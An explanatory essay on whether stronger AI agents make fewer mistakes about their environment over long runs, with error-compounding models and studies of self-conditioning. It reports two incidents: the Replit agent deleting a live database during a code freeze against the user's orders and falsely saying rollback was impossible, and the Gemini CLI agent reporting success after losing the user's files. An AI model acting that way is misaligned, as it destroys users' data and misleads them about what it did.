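# Do more capable AI agents make fewer mistakes about the state of their environment over long tasks?

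## What an environment-state error is, and the two claims about it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes a system, decides what to do, and acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser. People use agents to write software, manage databases and fill in web forms. Agents sometimes do damage because they are wrong about the system they are working in. For example, an agent may carry on after a failed command as though the command had succeeded, or empty a live database that it mistook for a test copy. Both are environment-state errors, which occur when an agent acts on a false belief about its environment, so a false belief that never affects its actions does not count.

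Optimists expect these errors to fade as models become more capable. Critics expect longer runs with less supervision to produce more accidents even if the models improve.

### What an agent can know about its environment

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, breaks an agent's loop into stages. The agent receives an instruction, observes the environment, and uses its memory to plan and select an action. The action changes the environment, the agent updates its internal state, and the cycle starts again. A failure can occur at any stage and carry over into later cycles. A step is one action and its result, and a run is everything from receiving the task to stopping.

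The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools, returns their output to the model, records the run and applies permissions. For instance, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has settings for when and how often it must check with the user before it acts.

No agent sees its environment whole. A directory listing shows the names in one folder at one moment, and a database query returns only the rows that someone asked for. Meanwhile other people and programs go on changing things. The agent has to work from an estimate, and the formal name for that estimate is the belief state: how probable each possible condition of the environment is, given everything the agent has seen and done. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write it in a form that they credit to a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues:

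b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s_t is the true state of the environment at step t, and h_t is the history of the run up to that point. The formula belongs to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, which describes decisions by someone who gets clues about the state of the world but never sees it directly. In that theory the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a decision-maker who has it needs nothing else from the history in order to choose well. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes's rule turns the old belief into the new one:

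b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b_t(s)

The sum updates the old belief to reflect the expected effect of the action. The factor in front of the sum then raises or lowers each candidate state's probability according to how well that state explains what the agent saw.

Language models do not usually write out this calculation. Their estimate stays implicit in a growing text record. Luo and colleagues point out that this record mixes evidence about past states with later judgments, which makes it hard to tell which facts still hold. The formula is still a useful standard because it separates two ways of being wrong. An agent can draw a bad conclusion from good evidence, or a reasonable conclusion from too little evidence. The remedy for too little evidence is a re-check, which means looking at the environment again before relying on an earlier belief.

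### Four kinds of error

There are roughly four kinds of environment-state errors. The examples below come from a table of typical failures by Wang and colleagues, who group them a little differently.

- An action that failed unnoticed. The operating system refuses a command for lack of permission, and the agent goes on to issue commands that depend on it.
- An outdated observation, something the agent saw correctly that has since changed. Columns in a database get new names, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old ones.
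- The wrong target. A page loads slowly behind a pop-up banner, and the agent applies its changes to one person's profile while taking it for another's. Taking a live system for a test copy is the same mistake with higher stakes.
- A fact assumed and never checked. The agent treats certain files as the user's own without looking up who owns them.

An action can also half-fail, or seem to fail when it worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies actions that are not all-or-nothing and tests four faults common in distributed systems. A timeout may occur after the server has done the work, so the agent sees a failure and may repeat the job. A compound operation may apply only some of its effects. Another process may have changed the data since the agent last looked. With delayed visibility, the action succeeds but a check made immediately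 afterwards still returns the old state, so the check itself misleads the agent.

Outdated observations were a dominant cause of failure in *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment whose conditions change while the agent is working. Models kept to the plan they had made before the change and called the same tools again with similar arguments. One model kept retrying a route that had become blocked. Another reallocated resources but never checked whether the full demand had been met. It treated the task as successful because every tool call had worked.

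Unchecked assumptions often start with the user. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a failure in which a user describes a device loosely and the agent accepts the description instead of checking it with an available diagnostic tool. The agent then troubleshoots or closes the task based on a state that may not exist. The same list includes agents that wrongly conclude they lack a tool and give up part of the job. This is also a false belief, but it concerns the agent's own tools and is more likely to leave work undone than to destroy anything.

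### The Gemini CLI accident

A well-known accident from July 2025 shows how a single false belief can spread through a run. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July and treats it as Gupta's report. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's analysis, and Vanlightly retells the events in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes.

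Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new one. The agent answered, correctly, that it could not rename a folder from inside it. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files. What followed, on this account, was:

1. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, and the agent proceeded as though the folder existed.
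2. It moved the files to the missing folder. When the destination does not exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead. Each file in turn took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
3. It listed the original folder, found no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete.

Gupta then looked for the new folder, could not find it, and asked the agent to reverse what it had done. The agent searched for files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly calls the problem "mental model drift" and doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair, because it would be acting on the same false belief that caused the damage.

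The agent did check the original folder, but a re-check helps only if its result would be different when the belief is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent was 98% sure the new folder existed. The original folder would be empty whether the moves had succeeded or destroyed the files. Because an empty listing is about equally probable in both cases, Bayes's rule leaves the belief at about 98%, however often the agent repeats the listing. Listing the destination would have settled the matter. Gupta faults the agent for omitting this "read-after-write" check, which means reading back what one has just written.

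The exact mechanism of the accident is still disputed. Commenters on Hacker News quote Gupta's caveat that he knew almost nothing about the Windows tool and had analysed the failure with the help of AI. One objects that `move`, given many files and a single missing destination, stops with an error and overwrites nothing. Another points out that repeated overwriting should have left one file on the desktop with the new folder's name, and that the printed output shows no such file. Commenters also suspected the harness, which confined the agent to the project folder even though the new folder lay outside it. One thought that the files might have reached a new folder after all and that the agent had then searched for it in the wrong place.

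The agent later said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but this is weak evidence for choosing between these versions because the model was working from the same incomplete record. In every version, the agent was wrong about where the files were and reported success without checking the destination.

### Misread instructions and crossed boundaries

Many accidents have other causes. A rough test is whether the agent would have acted differently if someone had given it a true description of the system just before the harmful action. If so, the error was factual. The Gemini accident meets this test on Gupta's account, because an agent asked to tidy up files has no reason to keep moving them into a folder it knows is missing.

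Misunderstanding an instruction is not an environment-state error, because the agent could know the true state of the environment and still make the mistake. Wang and colleagues give two examples in which an agent changes file permissions. In the first, the user asks for the change on all files "except those of mine", and the agent misreads the exception and changes every file. More facts about the files would not have helped. In the second, the agent means to spare the user's files but guesses which ones they are. Either mistake could leave files with the wrong permissions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a scheme for sorting agent failures, likewise lists failure to follow instructions separately from reliance on wrong or insufficient context and from actions that fail in execution.

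An agent can also know the state of the system and know the rule, and act anyway. The usual candidate is another accident from July 2025. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch anything, Vanlightly writes. The agent seems to have crossed a boundary, but it is harder to say whether it did so knowingly, because the order and the deletion don't show what the agent took the database to be. The agent also made a false claim about the system when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

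Sorting failures this way takes judgment, and the published categories do not line up exactly with errors of fact, so any count of environment-state errors is somewhat imprecise. The "false assumption" category of Wang and colleagues includes the guess about file ownership, but it also includes an agent that invents a name for a contact form after the user has forbidden it, because it assumes that a placeholder is acceptable. The second error is about what the user allows. On a pilot set of 40 runs, their human annotators reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One run could carry several labels, which seems right for cases like Replit's.

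The separation matters for predictions about better models because better perception should reduce errors of fact but does much less to reduce the others. An agent that knows which database is live can still delete it if it misreads the request or disregards the rule.

### The optimistic claim

The strongest form of the optimistic claim is that ordinary progress will make environment-state errors rare, without special safety work. The argument rests on incentives as much as on intelligence. An agent that is trying to finish a task gains nothing from being wrong about the system, so training that rewards finished tasks also rewards noticing that a command has failed. Customers who want the work done also want agents that notice these failures.

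The missing evidence is also usually easy to get. One more command would have exposed the missing folder in Gupta's case. A stronger model should be better at reading error messages, and at judging which of its earlier observations may be out of date and when another look is worth the extra step. It can also arrange its work so that a false belief does little harm, for example by copying files before moving them or trying a command on one file first. If errors per step fall faster than the number of steps grows, accidents of this kind decline.

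A distinction in alignment research gives optimists some support. The abstract of Paul Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) separates intent alignment, which is getting AI systems to try to do what people want, from competence. According to the abstract, competence might improve with time, while alignment is a separate challenge that will probably persist as systems become more sophisticated. The Gemini accident was a failure of competence, since nothing in it suggests that the agent was trying to destroy files.

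But the distinction only partly supports the optimistic claim. It puts these errors among the things that greater capability could fix, but "might improve" is much weaker than a forecast that accidents will become rare. The distinction also groups misread instructions with errors of fact, and it doesn't address how long agents run or who watches them. An agent with good intentions can still take an irreversible action, one whose effect nobody can undo from inside the run, such as deleting data that has no backup.

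### The counter-claim

Critics can accept most of this, because their argument is about exposure, meaning the number of chances to make an error. That number is the number of runs multiplied by the steps in each. Wang and colleagues argue that even a small error rate per step compounds across dependent steps, until an agent that is reliable on short tasks almost always fails on long ones. They tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models and concluded that scaling up the underlying models will not be enough without better planning, memory and control during the run.

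A longer run has more steps, and it also gives the environment more time to change, so more of what the agent has seen goes out of date. More later work also depends on any early mistake. The Gemini run was short, and Gupta noticed that the folder was missing. An unattended agent with the same false belief could have gone on to edit, delete or publish things based on it.

Supervision tends to shrink at the same time, partly by choice. Fortune reports that some programmers prefer to let the agent make more decisions on its own, in part because it saves time. The critics' strongest point is that people give an agent more freedom because it has become more reliable, so the progress that lowers the error rate also leads to longer runs and fewer checks. Trusted agents may also get access to more valuable systems, where one rare error can do more damage than many frequent ones did in a test folder.

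Both claims can be true if each step becomes safer while the total number of accidents rises. They conflict over whether error rates fall faster than exposure grows, and whether agents learn to catch a false belief before taking an irreversible action based on it.

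## How error rates add up over a long run

Suppose that every step of a run has the same chance p of introducing an environment-state error, whatever happened earlier. The agent gets through one step without an error with probability 1 − p, and through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error in the run is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is small, the result is close to n × p itself.

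An agent that makes fewer errors per step can still be more likely to make an error during a run if people let it run for longer. A hypothetical older agent that makes an error in 1 step out of 1,000 has a 4.9% chance of making at least one error in a 50-step run. If a newer agent makes an error in 1 step out of 10,000 but people let it run for 1,000 steps, its chance is 9.5%, about twice as high, even though its error rate per step is ten times lower.

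The risk per run therefore stays level only if p falls as fast as n grows. The newer agent runs twenty times as long, so it would need an error rate of 1 in 20,000 to bring the risk back to 4.9%.

Fifty steps is a realistic length for a coding task. The runs collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) average 28 steps on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and 33 on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, with the longest reaching 200. Errors can also lengthen a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A better agent may therefore need fewer steps for the same job, which lowers n as well as p.

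### From errors to damage

Many false beliefs cost only time. The expected number of damaging errors is

N × n × p × u × (1 − r)

N is the number of runs, u is the share of errors that affect an irreversible action, and r is the share of those errors that the agent, the harness or a person catches in time.

This example assumes that both agents do 1,000 runs and that 5% of their errors affect an irreversible action (u = 5%). The older agent makes 50 errors, of which an average of 2.5 affect an irreversible action. If it catches half of those (r = 50%), 1.25 damaging errors remain. The newer agent makes 100 errors, of which an average of 5 affect an irreversible action. If it catches 90% of those (r = 90%), only 0.5 remain. The newer agent does less damage despite making more errors, entirely because its catch rate is higher. With r at 50%, it would have caused 2.5 damaging errors, twice as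 many as the older agent.

People also tend to use a better agent more. With ten times as many runs, the newer agent's total rises from 0.5 to 5. To keep the total at the older agent's 1.25, the newer agent would have to catch 97.5% of the errors that matter.

The comparison depends on how mistakes are counted. The table assumes, again for illustration, that the older agent does one hour of skilled human work in its 50 steps and the newer agent does ten hours of such work in its 1,000 steps.

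| Damaging errors | Older agent, 1,000 runs | Newer agent, 1,000 runs | Newer agent, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million steps | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per 1,000 runs | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per 1,000 hours of work | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In total | 1.25 | 0.5 | 5 |

Over 10,000 runs, the newer agent causes more accidents in total, even though its accident rate is lower by every measure. The risk per run is the relevant figure for someone handing over a single job. For a company with a fixed amount of work, the relevant figure is the risk per hour of work, which is 25 times lower with the newer agent. A list of publicly reported accidents reflects the total, so it can grow even while every agent on the market becomes safer to use.

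The formula for damage needs weaker assumptions than the formula for at least one error. It gives the same expected number even if errors cluster in a few runs and most runs have none, as long as p is the average rate. But r has to be the catch rate for errors that could do damage. An agent that notices 90% of its mistyped file names may notice far fewer of its mistakes about which database is live. The formula also counts every damaging error equally, whether it destroys an afternoon's notes or a company's records.

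### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord's hypothesis was that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

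S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate x, which is ln(x)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, T. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times T, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T, and the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. The best model in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 the curve predicts, which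 Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The break-even rule also applies when task length is measured in human time instead of steps. If people lengthen runs in proportion to the agent's 50% horizon, the failure rate per run does not fall. Suppose the horizon grows from one hour to sixteen. The agent's failure rate on one-hour tasks drops from 50% to about 4%, but a user who moves on to sixteen-hour tasks still sees half of them fail. A cautious user who always keeps runs to a seventieth of the horizon gets a 1% failure rate per run with every generation of models.

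Ord's model concerns failed tasks, which differ from environment-state errors. An agent can fail a task by giving up without breaking anything, or it may delete the wrong folder and still deliver what the user asked for. The model is therefore useful here for the shape of the curve, but not for estimating the level of risk.

### The argument that long outputs must go wrong

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of a related argument, that language models cannot be reliable at length at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If each token has a chance e of leading the text away from every acceptable answer, and nothing later can bring it back, then the probability that all n tokens are acceptable is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as n grows. *The pitfalls of next-token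 prediction* (2024) treats this as the problem of "snowballing" errors. In posts reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun grants that training can reduce e but maintains that it cannot remove the problem.

The algebra behind the error-compounding argument is correct. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a fully correct output would halve about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. But even at 0.1%, a model would produce a correct 10,000-token text less than once in 20,000 attempts, and long outputs from current models are much more coherent than that rate implies.

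Miranda traces the difficulty to the assumptions that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors cannot be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself along the way.

The LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objects that a model only needs to produce a long sequence of actions that makes sense, not one particular sequence. For example, two quite different series of commands can both move a set of files to the right place.

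Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become rarer as text accumulates. Their model has two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. How quickly reliability falls depends on how k grows with n. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability still falls to zero, but more slowly than an exponential. If it grows with the logarithm of n, the decline follows a power law, which is slower still. If a task contains only a fixed number of key decisions, reliability stops falling once the AI model has made them. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this mathematical model from other people's findings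 and did not fit it to data.

The idea also applies to agents, since a run of 1,000 steps may contain only a few dozen that could do harm. But k seems less likely to have an upper limit for an agent than for an essay, because a long run on a live system always has new files to touch, and old observations keep going out of date.

### What feedback and repair change

For agents, the most important reply to the divergence argument is that they see the result of each step and can use it to find and repair mistakes. Mathematical versions of the argument have to assume that such repair is impossible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline for long outputs by explicitly assuming that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the code violates that assumption.

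Some critics of language models agree that feedback is the remedy. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) restates the exponential argument and contrasts language models with systems that keep an explicit record of the world's state and correct it against what they observe. In a game built for the comparison, agents with direct access to such a record won about 79% of the time and language models about 11%. The comparison is uneven because the winning agents had also trained on the game, but the result fits the view that keeping track of state is language models' weak point.

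Wang, Wen and colleagues use a model to show how much repair could matter. In the model, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. Without repair, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 64% survive.

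In this model, repair slows the exponential decline but does not stop it. A contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of failure at each step, so one error in six ends in failure. This lowers the effective failure rate from 3% to roughly 0.5% per step, but the share of surviving runs still halves about every 150 steps, leaving only about 1% at 1,000 steps. Repair has the same limit in the damage formula, where catching errors multiplies p by 1 − r but leaves n unchanged. LeCun's opponents are right that repair can make long runs practical, but it cannot undo an irreversible action, so the risk keeps adding up if the catch rate is constant and below 100%.

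To hold the risk level as runs grow, the catch rate has to rise too, and in one setting this turned out to be cheap. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move they asked the model repeatedly, each time showing it only the current position, the previous move and the strategy. They accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any alternative. If the model is right with probability q on a single try, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right answer gets ahead by k votes first is

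1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the error rate per move to about one in a billion, so a run of a million moves would succeed 99.9% of the time. In practice, the system made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works only if the errors on different tries are largely unrelated. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves with two wrong votes than they would expect by chance, and reduced the number by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Errors about the state of the environment are harder to correct by voting, because every sample is based on the same evidence, which may be incomplete. The Hanoi prompt contains the full position. In the Gemini accident, a hundred samples would all have been based on the same record, which lacked a check on the destination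 folder, and many might have reached the same false conclusion. Voting can reduce errors in reasoning from good evidence, but the agent has to check the environment again to get evidence it lacks.

### Whether errors make further errors more likely

A constant rate is also doubtful because an agent reads its own record, mistakes included. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation in which each earlier error left in the context raises the chance of another. The error rate at step t is then

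q_t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the rate for a clean record and c is the strength of the effect. If c is 0.01, the rate at the hundredth step is 2.7 times the rate at the first. Nobody has fitted these values, and the approximation breaks down on long runs because the predicted rate eventually exceeds 100%. There is experimental support for the direction of the effect, though: Wang, Wen and colleagues cite work in which planting errors in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

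Two studies of success on tasks of increasing length seem to show that the error rate rises during a run, but neither is conclusive. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks such as keeping a running set of account balances. A curve with a constant failure rate per step fit the results better than the two simple alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising failure rate, but accuracy would also fall if agents made new errors at a constant rate, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong until the agent corrects it, and these agents rarely recovered.

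In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks and concluded that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would imply. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times as long, a constant error rate would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. They attribute the gap to correlated errors, because an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

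Correlation between errors has the opposite effect by itself, because when errors bunch together in some runs, more of the other runs contain none. The example is also atypical. Under the same fourfold rule, eight of the ten models in the results did better on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. Mistral 24B succeeded on 62.6% of them, while the rule predicts about 30%.

### Other failure curves

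In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis of METR's data using the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate (the chance of failing at a given moment after surviving that far) declines as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

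For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but shortens the horizon at high reliability. At κ = 0.6, an agent would succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% at κ = 1. But its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon instead of 1/70. For the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, that is half a minute instead of nine minutes. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. This makes accidents hard to predict, because a tolerable rate of destroyed databases is far below 1%.

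It is also unclear whether the failure rate actually declines during a run. Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, and an agent succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 30% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds on 60% overall. For two-hour tasks, the success rates fall to 81% and 9%, which average 45%. This is well above the 36% (60% squared) that a single constant failure rate would predict. The combined failure rate therefore appears to decline over time, even though it stays constant within each task.

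Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that many of the fitted curves are equally compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, and that collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is true. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, since both involve two hours of the same risk. If the rate rises during a task, passing the two-hour task is less likely.

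Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a declining rate for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear because the effect disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The method also relies on a long task being like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per hour, the results would look the same as if the rate rose during a task.

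If the error rate really does rise within a task, the break-even rule would be stricter. Zhao's typical estimate for the strongest models in the newer data, using all tasks, implies that doubling a task's length nearly quadruples the accumulated risk. Error rates would then have to fall almost fourfold for each doubling in length. Testing whether the rate really rises would require stopping the same task at several lengths and running each version many times.

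## Whether stronger models make fewer mistakes per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that larger models make far fewer mistakes per step than smaller ones on simple bookkeeping tasks. But they also found that the error rate tends to rise during a run, partly because a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones.

### The running-total task

Some researchers had concluded that language models cannot reason, because the models failed at simple tasks once the tasks became long. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models in those experiments followed the correct plan at first and went wrong only later, which suggested that they knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that neither a bad plan nor missing knowledge could explain a failure.

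The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, it gets one word and must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right answer is −7. The task therefore supplies both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary). In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

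The experiment compared four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma 3 models from Google, with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish over the range tested.

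Most of these models would have scored about the same on a one-turn test. Their error rates barely differ on a single step, but the differences add up over a long run.

The models that Sinha and colleagues tested could do the individual operations reliably but had trouble carrying a changing value forward while doing something else. They stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

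*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found a similar effect of size on a different task. Qwen3 models processed a ledger of 400 records, and one of their jobs was to flag any record code that had appeared before. Late in the run, the chance per step of a first mistake at this job was about 1 in 77 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 1 in 620 for the 14-billion model and 1 in 2,200 for the 32-billion model, though the last figure is based on only two errors. The largest model also tended to fail early or not at all. Of its 20 runs, 5 contained an error of some kind within 25 steps and 6 had none in 400. If that pattern holds, a low average error rate could hide a minority of runs that go wrong almost immediately.

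### Why accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous answer. If the model wrongly reports 50 and the next number to add is 7, 57 counts as correct. Unlike in Mittal's account-balance test, one early mistake therefore did not make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the history and the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss with an entirely correct history had to come from length, and any further loss as they added wrong answers had to come from the errors.

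Both causes were real, but only one of them weakened in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was correct. When it contained errors, they became less accurate as the share of errors grew, just as the smaller models did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the way it has been going. This lets a model pick up a task from a few examples, but it also makes the model likely to add more mistakes to a history full of them. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no obvious reason for size to help.

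*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes the same tendency in question answering. Models often repeated wrong answers from earlier in a conversation, and became more likely to do so as the wrong answers accumulated. A model's initial competence made little difference.

A single false value can also persist without causing any new errors. In one of Serval's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model had to number each record, and it made no mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's past answers by ten, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the false number. With a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Putting irrelevant text before each record also made the model miscount at some point in every run. This is worrying for agents, whose records are full of tool output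 unrelated to the value they need to remember.

Earlier mistakes may sometimes help agents recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error during a task recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error are probably easier to fix, and that alone would make the same-type rate higher.

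### What reasoning before answering changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues used the versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. These models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their past answers were wrong, even when all were. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers and not just likely continuations. Another is that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

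Simpler remedies were less effective. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when told to think step by step. Asking models to verify their previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes in the verification itself. Majority voting, which had been so effective on the Towers of Hanoi, brought only a marginal gain. Removing older turns from the record did work, but this is safe only when the agent will never need the information in them, as in the running-total task, where the latest total is all the agent needs from the earlier turns.

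Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. The table gives the longest sums that reasoning models got right at least 80% of the time. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes a constant error rate per step.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
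|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models came out in 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The eighteenfold gap between the first and the last is still informative, because these were all leading models that would have scored close together on many short tests.

Much of what looks like poor memory in models may come from not writing out intermediate steps. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on keeping track of a number without writing down intermediate results. The models got 84.9% of single calculations right but only 31.7% of the problems with three to seven updates. On the same problems, accuracy rose to 88.0% when the models had a larger output budget and instructions to write out their steps. Most of the improvement came from the instructions.

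Small models can also carry exact values through a long series of tool calls if they keep their reasoning. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The calculation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it exactly right. Another 71 runs, some aborted during development, produced none. When the harness deleted the model's earlier reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. The Qwen3 models had done well with their earlier reasoning deleted, so the best way to manage an agent's record may depend on how its developer trained the model. In several failed runs, the model misjudged how far it had got, jumping from round 39 of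 the calculation to round 48 and then finishing as if nothing were missing.

Reasoning also doesn't always protect a model from errors it notices. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution and examined the cases where they correctly judged it to be wrong. In those cases, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse on a number puzzle than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the draft. An agent may therefore notice a mistake in its record and still be influenced by it.

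### Newer models and longer records

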